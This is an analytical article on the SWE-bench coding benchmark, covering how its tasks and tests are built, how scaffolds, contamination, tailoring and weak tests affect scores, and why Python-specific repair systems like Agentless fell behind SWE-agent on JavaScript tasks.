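# Contamination and overfitting on the SWE-bench leaderboard

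## What SWE-bench measures and how a score can mislead

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, for AI systems that repair software. Each task supplies the source code of a real program and a written description of a problem with it, and the system has to change the code to fix the problem. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) published 2,294 such tasks in *SWE-bench*, taken from twelve open-source Python projects. A public leaderboard ranks systems by the percentage they solve.

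The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In July 2026, the two leading entries on the leaderboard for Verified, a 500-task subset, had each solved 396 tasks, or 79.2%, according to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). AI companies came to quote the Verified score whenever they released a model, and readers often took it as a measure of how well the model programs. But OpenAI, which had helped to build Verified, stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). How such a score can mislead depends on how the tasks are made and what counts as solving them.

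### From a pull request to a task

The twelve projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss software. A project's files and their history make up its repository. Anyone can open an issue there to report a bug or request a feature, and anyone can answer it with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the maintainers merge or reject. Careful developers include tests in the same pull request. These are short programs that run the code and check the result. So a merged pull request often contains a problem, its solution and a way to check it, all written by people who had no benchmark in mind.

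Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that were merged, resolved an issue and changed test files. They separated each one's changes to test files from the rest of its changes, which they called the gold patch and which is the developers' own fix. Then they ran the tests with and without the gold patch, and dropped every candidate where the software would not install or where no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped candidates whose tests appeared to call a function introduced by the gold patch, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. The remaining 2,294 candidates are the benchmark's instances.

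A system working on an instance receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix. It is not given the gold patch or the tests. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average repository has 438,000 lines of code. The median gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function. Much of the work is therefore localisation, which means finding the files, classes or functions to change. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the gold patch edits, the share of issues it resolved rose from 1.96% to 4.8%.

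An automatic evaluation program takes a clean copy of the old repository, installs it, adds the developers' test files, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they are used to judge whether the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the gold patch, so they are used to check that the system's patch has not broken something else. An instance counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a missing result counts as a failure. The resolve rate, the number on the leaderboard, is the share of instances resolved.

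The median instance has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Both kinds come from the test files that the original pull request changed, so the rest of the project's test suite doesn't affect the grade.

### One instance worked through

The instance django__django-11099 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Robert Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that Django's check on new usernames had a hole in it. Two validators, one for plain ASCII characters and one for Unicode, compared the name with this pattern, a regular expression:

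`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the text and the `$` marks its end. The pattern allows one or more characters between them, each a letter, digit, underscore, `.`, `@`, `+` or `-`. But in Python `$` also matches just before a line break that ends the text, so the pattern accepts "alice" followed by a line break. Grosse suggested replacing `^` with `\A` and `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, and named the module that holds the two validators.

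The gold patch, which OpenAI reprints, changes two lines in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z` in each validator. It keeps `^` because a developer on the ticket had confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave the same under the settings Django uses here. A system that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would write a slightly different patch with identical behaviour. That patch should pass, since grading depends on what the code does and not on whether its text matches the gold patch.

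Under the general rule, at least one hidden test must fail with the old `$` and pass once `\Z` replaces it. That test presumably gives a validator a name that ends in a line break. The pass-to-pass tests guard against cruder fixes, such as a pattern that rejects every name. A patch that corrects the ASCII validator but not the Unicode one leaves half of the bug in place, yet the instance could still count as resolved if the developers didn't test both.

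### The subsets and the kind of work they contain

Five of the twelve projects supply 80% of SWE-bench's 2,294 instances. Django alone supplies 850, or 37%, and the algebra system SymPy supplies 386, while the small web framework Flask supplies 11.

Running all 2,294 instances is expensive, so in March 2024 the SWE-bench team released Lite, a subset of 300 instances from eleven of the projects, selected to favor small, self-contained bugs. According to the SWE-bench site, the team removed instances that had descriptions of fewer than 40 words, gold patches that edit more than one file or more than three separate places, or tests that check the wording of error messages, then sampled from the rest.

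OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to filter out unfair instances. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company suspected many instances had descriptions too vague to act on or tests that required things the issue never mentioned. It hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen instances. Three developers labelled each instance, and a single serious objection was enough to remove it, which eliminated 68.3% of the sample. From those that remained, OpenAI took as many of the harder instances as it could, chose the rest at random, and released the resulting 500 in August 2024. Verified soon became the version most people meant by "SWE-bench".

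SWE-bench Verified draws an even larger share of its tasks from Django than the full set does. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 46%. In principle, a system that could repair only Django would score 46%.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, draws on an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the benchmark's 500 tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. OpenAI's reviewers had estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. They put 39% at under fifteen minutes, 52% at between fifteen minutes and an hour, and three tasks at more than four hours. Tasks with longer estimates tend to have larger gold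 patches, which average 5 changed lines in the fastest group, 14 in the next, and 50 among the tasks of one to four hours.

Those times may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a trial by the evaluation group METR in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four of the "under fifteen minutes" tasks. Four tasks are too few to settle much, but the results suggest caution about calling the work trivial.

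SWE-bench tests a narrow range of work because of how it was built. A pull request that resolves a specific issue and includes its own tests is likely to be a small, isolated repair. Human reviewers then removed vaguely described issues for Verified, although an engineer with more context might have solved some of them. Half of the remaining issues date from 2020 or earlier. Very few tasks involve designing a new feature or working out what a client with a vague request wants. Even without contamination or overfitting, a score of 80% on Verified would therefore only show that a system completed 80% of a set of small, well-described repairs in a dozen well-known Python projects.

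### The model and its scaffold

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run tests. This software is called a scaffold, and it also supplies the model's prompts and a procedure for repairing code. One well-known scaffold, SWE-agent, gives the model a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checks the code for mistakes, and a command for searching a directory. Other scaffolds have the model write several patches and then choose among them.

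A leaderboard entry scores a model and its scaffold together, so one model's score can vary widely between scaffolds. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on the Verified board with nine scaffolds and resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 instances, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Across all models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. By comparison, the thirty best entries on the whole board lay within 8.8 points of each other. On Lite, OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, CodeR.

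These comparisons cover only what teams chose to submit, so a scaffold's high score may partly reflect a skilled team or one that spent longer adjusting its system. Three submissions that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same named scaffold, at different dates, resolved 198, 277 and 314 instances. Controlled figures are scarcer, but they also suggest that scaffolds affect scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent design, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with a minimal scaffold and 63.2% with SWE-agent and its tools. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together in February 2026, the scores of the models it re-ran improved significantly, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

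Subtracting a fixed amount for the scaffold doesn't isolate the model's contribution to a score, because a scaffold's effect depends on the model it is used with. Liu and colleagues compared two scaffolds and found that one did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. The public record often doesn't show which model was used with which scaffold, since only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions had a single usable model label.

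For comparing models, the SWE-bench site offers a separate view in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that provides little more than a command line. The score of the whole system, scaffold included, is more useful to someone choosing a finished product. For questions about the model itself, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running it in several scaffolds and reporting how far the conclusions change, since even a simple scaffold can suit one model better than another.

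### How a score can depart from ability

Four things can push a resolve rate above what the system would achieve on fresh work of the same kind.

Tailoring means building assumptions about SWE-bench's language, repositories or conventions into the scaffold. A mild example is a search tool that supports only Python files, which causes no problems until someone uses the system on a Java project.

Competition can inflate the top score even without these assumptions. Many teams try many variants on the same public instances and submit the best. The winning variant ranks first partly because it happened to suit those instances, so its score will tend to be lower on others.

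Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. This could easily happen with the username instance, because Django's website publishes the corrected patterns as part of its source code. If a model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, is later than the fix, the model may well have been trained on the answer, but it may still be unable to produce it. Contamination makes memorisation, the ability to recall specific training content, possible but does not guarantee it.

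Finally, a wrong fix can pass the tests. The half-finished username patch would pass if the tests checked only one validator. Code that passes the available tests without correctly fixing the issue is the result of test overfitting, even if nobody intended it.

Tests can also make the score too low by rejecting correct fixes, for instance when they require a detail that the issue never mentioned. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of bad test by defining a valid task as one whose tests accept all the solutions that do what the instruction asks, and no others.

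These problems undermine different inferences from a score. A system that resolves an instance through tailoring or a remembered answer may produce a correct patch that a Django maintainer could merge, but its success doesn't show that it can fix bugs in a project its developers never studied and the model was never trained on. When the tests are too weak, a patch can pass without fixing even the bug it was written for. Better tests would expose those faulty patches but do nothing about tailoring or remembered answers.

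### The transfer gap

A natural way to check a SWE-bench score is to test the same system on other, comparable tasks. The transfer gap is the system's resolve rate on SWE-bench minus its resolve rate on those tasks, in percentage points. A system that resolves 60% of SWE-bench tasks and 40% of the others has a transfer gap of 20 points and a relative drop (the gap divided by the SWE-bench rate) of one third.

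It is tempting to read those 20 points as the amount of inflation. To see why that is a mistake, write a score as *a* + *i* − *d*. Here *a* is the rate the system would reach on fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty with perfect tests, *i* is what inflation adds and *d* is what over-strict tests take away. With 1 for SWE-bench and 2 for the other tasks, the gap is

(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*i*₁ − *i*₂) − (*d*₁ − *d*₂).

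The single measured number combines three differences. If the other tasks are harder, the first bracket alone can produce a large gap even when the system's score isn't inflated. The word "comparable" in the definition is meant to rule this out, but no two sets of real bugs match exactly.

Dan and colleagues give an example from a newer benchmark, a cleaned-up set of 642 tasks in several programming languages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in mini-SWE-agent, resolved 94.9% of the full set and 58.8% of a 51-task split of harder tasks. Both scores used the same scaffold and grading procedure. If the 51 tasks had come from another benchmark, a reader might easily have blamed contamination for the 36.1-point gap. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% on the same split, so the effect of difficulty also depends on the strength of the system.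 A small gap can simply mean that neither set of tasks was hard for the system.

The version of the benchmark can also change a score substantially. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rise could have come from Verified having a larger share of easy instances, so OpenAI also compared scores within each difficulty band, averaged over several scaffolds. Scores rose within the bands too, most clearly in the two easiest, as one would expect if the review behind Verified had removed tasks that no system could fairly pass.

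Identifying a cause requires a comparison that holds other factors constant. Shibaev and colleagues partly did this with seven publicly released models that other groups had further trained on records of AI agents resolving SWE-bench-style issues. They compared each model with its base model on Verified and four other sets of tasks. Three of these used Django: writing a method from its description, completing a half-written method, and repairing a deliberately broken method. The fourth was LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained programming puzzles. Because the base model faces the same tasks, their difficulty cannot explain why a gain on one set does not appear on another.

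The extra training raised scores on Verified by 13.4 to 33.2 points. On the other tasks, the trained models did worse than the base model in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in ten. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, rose from 7.0% to 40.2% on Verified. It gained 2.5 points at writing methods and lost 7.2 points at repairing them in the project that makes up almost half of Verified.

That is fairly strong evidence that a large gain on SWE-bench can be a narrow one. It doesn't show whether the models had learned patterns specific to the benchmark or a real but limited skill, such as navigating a repository as an agent. Most of the differences on the other tasks are also small and come from single runs, and two of the seven models did badly partly because they sometimes failed to follow the task instructions. The Verified scores also came from the developers' own reports, while Shibaev and colleagues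 ran the Django tasks without an agent scaffold, so their test was unlikely to detect a skill that depends on being able to search and run code.

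## Repair systems built around Python and SWE-bench's repositories

A scaffold counts as tailored to SWE-bench if its code or prompts rely on something that is true of SWE-bench's tasks but may not be true of other repair work. This definition does not depend on the model's training data.

Contamination, by contrast, is a property of the model. Switching to a model with none of the twelve projects in its training data would remove the contamination but not the tailoring, and moving the old model to a new scaffold would do the reverse. The two also affect different tasks. A search tool that reads only Python works as well on a Python bug from last week as on one from 2019, but a remembered fix doesn't help with last week's bug.

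A simple way to tailor a scaffold to SWE-bench's conventions is to have it screen its own patches with the pass-to-pass tests that the benchmark's data files list for every instance. Nobody fixing a newly reported bug has such a list. At the maintainers' request, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) did not use the list in *Agentless*. They report that it would have raised their system's result on Lite from 96 to 98 of the 300 instances.

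A repair system can be tailored to a language much more deeply. In *SWE-bench Multimodal* (October 2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tried to run the four leading open-source systems on JavaScript programs, and only one was easy to adapt. The difference came from how each system finds and repairs bugs.

### How the four systems work

Agentless, AutoCodeRover and Moatless all depend on abstract syntax trees, which a parser builds from source code. In the tree, a file contains classes, a class contains methods and so on, so a tool can look up a class by name instead of searching the text for it. Each language has its own grammar and needs its own parser. Python comes with one, the `ast` module, which reads only Python.

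Agentless runs the same procedure on every issue and calls the language model at set points. The model never decides what to do next.

1. Agentless prints the repository's folders and files as an indented tree, and the model names the files that most likely need changes. Agentless also cuts the files into chunks and finds those closest in meaning to the issue. It combines the two results and keeps three files. This step works in any language.
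2. It reduces each file to a skeleton, which keeps the headers of classes and functions and drops their contents. For the module with Django's two username validators, the skeleton would show little more than two class names and the fields they set. The model picks the classes and functions worth a closer look. This step assumes Python, because Agentless uses `ast` to find where each class and function begins and ends.
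3. The model reads the full code of those classes and functions and names the places to edit. Agentless repeats this four times to get four sets of places.
4. For each set, the model writes ten patches, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. That format suits any language, but the worked examples in the prompts are in Python.
5. The model writes 40 versions of a Python test script that should reproduce the problem. Agentless runs them on the old code, discards those that fail to reproduce it and keeps the most common of the rest. It then keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests and, among these, the ones that pass the new script. The most frequent patch wins. To recognise identical patches, Agentless first rewrites the code in a standard layout, again with `ast`.

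With GPT-4o, this procedure resolved 32.0% of Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per issue, the best result of any open-source system at the time. The last step was the least reliable. Agentless found a script that reproduced the problem for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those scripts reported success when Xia and colleagues applied the gold patch.

AutoCodeRover (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) leaves more to the model. It supplies seven search commands that find a class, method or snippet of code, either anywhere in the repository or within a named file or class. The model issues several commands at once, reads the results and decides whether it needs another round. For one Django issue, the task was to make an error message include the invalid value a user had chosen. The model searched for `ModelChoiceField`, the class named in the issue, and for a `clean` method that it guessed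 the class would have. The class had no such method, but the search result listed two others, `validate` and `to_python`. The model read both and picked `to_python`, which raised the error. A separate series of model calls then wrote the patch, with up to three attempts.

AutoCodeRover searches Python syntax trees and checks each patch for Python mistakes such as bad indentation. Its search commands are built on the assumption that classes and methods are the natural units in which to look for a bug. The fixed set of commands was a limitation even within Python. SWE-agent resolved 23 Lite instances that AutoCodeRover did not, and Zhang and colleagues say the main reason was that AutoCodeRover's model called commands that didn't exist, such as one for finding a file by name.

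Moatless, by the developer Albert Örwall, converts every file into a syntax tree and joins the trees into one graph of the code, stored in a searchable index. The model queries the index and uses the code it retrieves to write a repair. Yang and colleagues found that the index is built for trees that follow Python's way of organising code into classes, although the graph could in principle represent any language. On Lite, Moatless resolved 26.7% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.7% with GPT-4o.

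SWE-agent, introduced by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), lets the model work at a Linux command line and adds a few commands for viewing, searching and editing files. It has no fixed procedure and builds no syntax tree for its searches. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command, then sees the output. A search that finds more than 50 matches returns only a suggestion to narrow the query. To save space, the scaffold shrinks all but the last five outputs to a single line each.

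SWE-agent's clearest Python-specific part is its editor's syntax check, which discards a faulty edit to a Python file and reports the error to the model. Files in other languages lose at most this safeguard. SWE-agent's developers tuned its commands on SWE-bench's development split, a separate set of tasks meant for tuning, so the design is not independent of the benchmark. But there was already some sign that it would transfer to other languages. On HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging exercises, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.7% in Python, 89.7% in JavaScript and 87.9% in Java. Those exercises involve little code, so they don't test whether it can find a bug in a large repository.

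### Moving them to JavaScript

SWE-bench Multimodal collects tasks from 17 JavaScript projects that produce visual output, such as web interfaces, maps, diagrams or highlighted code. Every task has an image or video in its issue or its tests. The test split has 517 tasks from 12 projects, and tasks from the other five make up a development split for tuning.

*SWE-Bench Multimodal* gives two totals for its tasks, 617 in the abstract and 619 in the body. The counts for individual projects add up to 619, including 102 development tasks. An appendix gives 100 development tasks, which would explain the 617. The abstract of the version published in 2025 still gives 617. The leaderboard scores fewer tasks. SWE-bench's description page for the benchmark gives 517 test tasks, and the current leaderboard lists 480.

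The original Agentless resolved none of the development tasks. Yang and colleagues replaced `ast` with Tree-sitter, a parsing library that covers many languages, but Agentless still resolved none because its localisation code made further assumptions about the shape of the tree. It began to work only after they spent 15 hours writing a custom JavaScript parser to fit its logic. They also put JavaScript examples in the prompts and replaced the indented folder tree with full file paths, since models otherwise tended to name files that did not exist. They called the result Agentless JS.

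Agentless JS lacked two filters that the original Agentless had. It did not discard patches with syntax errors, because JavaScript exists in several versions and the checker kept rejecting valid code. It also did not discard patches that broke existing tests. Yang and colleagues describe that check as manual and left it out because they wanted a fully automatic system.

Yang and colleagues gave up on adapting AutoCodeRover to JavaScript. They rewrote its search commands for JavaScript syntax trees, but the trees differed so much from Python's that the commands led to the wrong places. Fixing this would have required a new search system, and the result would no longer have been AutoCodeRover. They add that its tools relied on prior knowledge of the repositories in SWE-bench, the most serious form of tailoring in the study. But they give no example, and nothing in Zhang and colleagues' description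 of the seven search commands is specific to one repository, although it uses issues from SymPy and Django as illustrations.

Yang and colleagues had similar trouble adapting Moatless to JavaScript. They started from Örwall's own unfinished attempt to support the language. JavaScript code often isn't organized around classes, and the adapted version missed much of the code written that way.

A fifth system, Aider, shows that a parser for many languages isn't enough to make a system work on JavaScript. Aider already used Tree-sitter, so its localisation was easy to adapt. But it also checks the syntax of each patch and has the model retry after an error, and that check often rejected valid JavaScript. Yang and colleagues left Aider out too.

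To adapt SWE-agent, the researchers mainly had to add a way to pass images to the model and install each project's dependencies. They tested three versions: SWE-agent Base kept the original commands, SWE-agent JS added a syntax check for JavaScript, and SWE-agent M added a web browser and tools for taking and viewing screenshots. For comparison, they included a simple retrieval baseline, which finds the files whose words best match the issue, puts them in the prompt and has the model write a patch in one go. The resolve rates on the 517 test tasks were as follows.

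| System | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent M | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| SWE-agent JS | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent Base | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Agentless JS | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Retrieval baseline | 6.0% | 5.0% |

With GPT-4o, Agentless scored 32.0% on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-agent scored 18.3%. On the JavaScript tasks, SWE-agent did better than Agentless, and Agentless JS with GPT-4o did worse than a baseline that does not analyse the code.

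### Why Agentless lost the bug

Yang and colleagues traced much of the problem to localisation. They compared the files that each system chose with the files that the gold patch edits, and summarised the match as an F1 score. If *P* is the share of the chosen files that are correct and *R* is the share of the correct files that the system chose, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the gold patch edits two files and a system picks three, one of them correct, its precision *P* is 1/3, its recall *R* is 1/2, and its F1 is 0.4. A perfect match gives an F1 of 1. On the development split, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-agent had an F1 of 0.367 and Agentless JS had 0.142.

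A task from grommet, a library of web interface components, illustrates one cause. JavaScript has several ways to define a function. In simplified form, a component called `Tab` could begin with either of these lines:

`function Tab(props) { ... }`

`const Tab = (props) => { ... }`

The top line declares a function by name, much as Python does. The bottom line creates a function without a name, called an arrow function, and stores it in a constant. Other code can use both the same way, but a tool that builds its skeleton from declared classes and functions finds `Tab` in the top line and may miss it in the bottom one.

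Yang and colleagues had added parsing steps to cover such differences, but Agentless JS still did not recognise grommet's `Tab`, an arrow function that contained the bug. The skeleton, which was meant to help the model by leaving out irrelevant code, therefore omitted `Tab`. As a result, the system wrote an entirely new `Tab` in another style during the repair phase, whereas the gold patch makes a small change to the existing one. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the raw code, it correctly identified `Tab` as the faulty component.

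The example explains a failure better than it explains a difference in scores. SWE-agent M and the retrieval baseline, both using GPT-4o, also failed on all 21 grommet tasks, so finding the right component might not have been enough to solve them.

### Whether this amounts to overfitting

Yang and colleagues end by encouraging solutions that "do not overfit to SWE-bench or Python repositories". A charge of overfitting depends on three claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before: that scores fell, that assumptions in the scaffolds caused the fall, and that developers made those assumptions to suit SWE-bench.

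With GPT-4o, Agentless's score fell by 90% in relative terms from SWE-bench Lite to the JavaScript test split, while SWE-agent Base's fell by about 35%. AutoCodeRover and Moatless have no score on the new tasks, so the study shows only that adapting them would take a lot of work.

The cause is harder to establish, since the new tasks differ from the old ones in more than language. Annotators judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks whose issues included them. In a sample of 100 tasks, they estimated that 44% would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 6% for Lite. Only 40% of the gold patches change a single file, compared with 83% in SWE-bench. Any of these differences could lower a system's score even if it did not depend on a Python parser.

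Images probably account for only part of the fall. On the development split, withholding them from SWE-agent JS lowered its resolve rate from 11% to 8% with GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The retrieval baseline lost two to three points. This comparison can't detect cases where a model receives an image but misreads it.

Every system faced the same images and hard tasks. These explain why all the scores were low, but they don't readily explain why Agentless, which was well ahead of SWE-agent on Lite, fell so far behind it with the same model. The unmodified system's score of zero, the low F1 and the grommet case all suggest that the problem was localisation.

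But other factors complicate the comparison. Agentless narrows its search to three files, which suits a benchmark where most fixes change one file but handicaps it on larger fixes in any language. Agentless JS also ran without its two filters. Yang and colleagues describe giving SWE-agent and the retrieval baseline the example code that some issues link to, but don't mention doing so for Agentless. The missing filters can't explain why Agentless JS scored below the retrieval baseline with GPT-4o, because the baseline had no filters either, but the example code might explain part of the gap.

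One project, the mapping library openlayers, also has an outsized effect on the results. It supplies 79 of the 517 test tasks and 41 of the 63 that SWE-agent M resolved with GPT-4o. Agentless JS resolved three of the 79, while the simple retrieval baseline resolved about 24. All three systems did poorly on the other eleven projects, where SWE-agent M resolved 5.0% of tasks, Agentless JS 3.0% and the baseline under 2%. Agentless JS therefore did especially badly on a project where GPT-4o could evidently fix many of the bugs.

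Another worry is that five of SWE-agent's seven authors also worked on the study. They knew their own system best and could have adapted it with more care than its rivals. The test split provides partial evidence that extra care didn't produce SWE-agent's advantage, because the adapted versions, SWE-agent JS and M, did not beat SWE-agent Base, which kept the original commands. The adapted versions had led on 50 development tasks, scoring between 24% and 28% against Base's 18%, but each task was worth two percentage points, so that lead may have been luck. Yang and colleagues also consulted the developers of Agentless and Moatless. Agentless JS may still be weaker than its own developers could have made it, but SWE-agent's 12% doesn't seem to depend on special treatment.

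Contamination could in principle also distort the comparison, if GPT-4o had seen the fixes for some of the JavaScript tasks. Yang and colleagues checked this by comparing results on tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff in October 2023. SWE-agent M with GPT-4o resolved 11.0% of the earlier tasks and 47.1% of the later ones. Nearly half of that surprising rise reflects the mix of projects, because openlayers supplies many of the recent tasks. When they weighted each project's earlier resolve rate by the project's share of the later tasks, the earlier figure became 27.6%, still below the later one. Agentless JS and the retrieval baseline also did better after the cutoff.

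The check found no sign that leaked solutions had helped. But judging by the percentages, only 17 tasks came after the cutoff and SWE-agent M resolved eight of them, so a few different outcomes would change the result. The check also covers only the JavaScript tasks. If GPT-4o had memorised fixes from SWE-bench's Python projects, its scores there would be too high and the fall would look larger than it should. But memorisation would probably have helped both scaffolds on Lite, so it is a poor explanation for why their order reversed.

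The developers may have written for Python because the leaderboard contained nothing else, or because Python is one of the most widely used languages and a repair tool for it alone is a sensible product. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) makes the general case for giving an AI engineer program-analysis tools, such as search over syntax trees, on the grounds that language models alone can't give developers enough reason to trust their code.

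Specialisation brought benefits. On Lite, AutoCodeRover resolved 19% of tasks with GPT-4 at an average of $0.43 per task, and SWE-agent resolved 18% at $2.51. AutoCodeRover rose to 22% when Zhang and colleagues added a technique that compares which methods run in passing and failing tests. For that experiment they gave AutoCodeRover the developers' tests, which a system normally doesn't have, so the gain is an upper estimate of what the technique would add in practice.

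Overfitting usually means that a system does well on the examples its developers worked with and worse on new examples of the same kind. JavaScript bugs are a different kind of example, so results on them can't show whether a system overfit to SWE-bench. That would require testing on fresh bugs from other Python projects, which the study did not do. Its results support the narrower conclusion that, in 2024, several leading scaffolds were tailored so closely to Python that their scores gave little indication of how they would do in another language. This may not matter to a company that writes only Python.

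### The move to minimal scaffolds

All of these scores are now outdated. For a while, Agentless was the most influential of the four systems. OpenAI used it by default to report GPT-4o's results on Verified, and other developers built RepoGraph and Isoform on earlier versions of it. AutoCodeRover's second version reached 30.7% on Lite, and its successor SpecRover, which infers what each function should do before repairing it, reached 31.0%. Agentless and AutoCodeRover also influenced later benchmarks, and DeepSoftwareAnalytics' *OmniGIRL Leaderboard* credits both as groundwork. Other researchers later adapted some of the four systems to more programming languages. SWE-agent reached version 1.0 in March 2025 and was then the best open-source system on Lite, according to SWE-bench.

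Yang and colleagues had hypothesised that systems that generalise would give the model good ways to interact with a repository and leave the problem-solving to the model, with no hand-built procedure around it. The SWE-bench team's mini-SWE-agent, released in July 2025, took this further than SWE-agent had by dropping the special viewer, search commands and editor, leaving only Bash, the standard Linux command line.

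Gulati (2025) read mini-swe-agent's code and describes how it works in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*. Its core is a loop of about 100 lines that sends the task to the model, extracts a command from the reply, runs it and returns the output, repeating until the model finishes. None of these steps uses a parser for Python or any other language, so the model has to write its own text search to find a class.

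A year earlier, the SWE-agent paper had tested a similar design, a version of SWE-agent with only a command line. With GPT-4 Turbo, it resolved 11.0% of Lite, compared with 18.0% for the full SWE-agent, and only 7.3% without a worked example in the prompt. The models struggled to edit files with ordinary Linux commands and got no warning when an edit went wrong. By July 2025, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o with Agentless on the same 500 tasks in 2024.

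Better models are the most likely reason, since the scaffold had become simpler. Scaffolds still mattered, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about ten points higher on Verified with SWE-agent's tools than with a minimal scaffold. But newer models could do much of what the syntax trees and fixed procedures of 2024 had done for earlier models, without needing a separate parser for each language.

The default view of Verified now shows results for models that were all run in mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-bench team regards elaborate systems as valid ways to resolve issues, but it created the benchmark mainly to evaluate models. The maintainers say they do not tune the shared configuration for higher scores, a policy that addresses tailoring about as directly as a leaderboard can. However, they warn that results from version 2 of mini-SWE-agent, in which models issue commands through a built-in tool-calling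 feature instead of in plain text, may not be comparable with those from version 1. The programmer Simon Willison also points out that a shared prompt makes for a fair comparison of models but leaves the quality of different scaffolds unmeasured.

Scores on SWE-bench Multimodal have risen too. Claude Opus 5 resolved 59.4% in July 2026, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multimodal*, almost five times the best result of 2024. Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 59.0% earlier in the year. Its five trials ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on its system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a model, so the two models are effectively level. Anthropic still included the benchmark in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

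The website gmagazine gives Opus 5's score on Verified as 96.0%, a transfer gap of 36.6 points. Harder tasks and images could account for much of the gap, as they could in 2024. It is harder now to tell whether the scaffold contributes, because Anthropic ran both Opus 5 and Mythos Preview on Multimodal in an internal scaffold. In 2024, Yang and colleagues could read Agentless's code and find the parser.

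## Moving repair systems to other languages and other kinds of request

The 2024 JavaScript tests changed much more than the language. Later benchmarks allow narrower comparisons.

### What each comparison can isolate

A repair system generalises to the extent that it keeps its resolve rate when some aspect of the tasks changes, such as the programming language, the repository or the style of the request.

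Style is the easiest factor to isolate because a researcher can rewrite only the problem description and keep the instance's code, gold patch and tests. Any consistent change in the resolve rate must then come from the text.

Changing the repository makes for a less controlled comparison, even within Python, because the difficulty of the tasks may change too. Changing the language is even less controlled, because it always changes the repositories as well. A fair baseline for a Rust score is therefore a score on unfamiliar Python projects rather than a SWE-bench score.

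If two scaffolds run the same model on the same tasks, the difference in their scores reflects the scaffolds. But if a model and scaffold are moved together from Python to Java and the score falls, the cause could be a model that knows little Java or a scaffold that parses it badly. Telling these apart requires tests with at least two scaffolds and two languages.

A model may perform better in one scaffold because it was trained there. In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of agents working in one scaffold and then ran them in another. The switch lowered the models' scores by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the commands and output formats of the scaffold the models were trained in.

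### Two benchmarks beyond Python

Daoguang Zan and colleagues released Multi-SWE-bench in April 2025 with 1,632 instances in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference, *Multi-SWE-Bench* (2025), also includes Python and has 2,132 instances, which 68 expert annotators curated. The team tested Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, with nine models.

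Much of the work of adapting SWE-agent and OpenHands was mundane. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the adapted versions have new prompts and a list of files for Git, the version-control program, to ignore, so that compiled files don't end up in a patch. The SWE-agent version also shortens long outputs and fixes commands that crashed. In OpenHands, the display of a patch turned tabs into spaces. Go programmers indent with tabs, so this bug could make a correct Go fix unusable before it reached the grader, lowering a system's score even if the model and its repair procedure were sound. The adapted version avoids this by writing the patch straight to a file.

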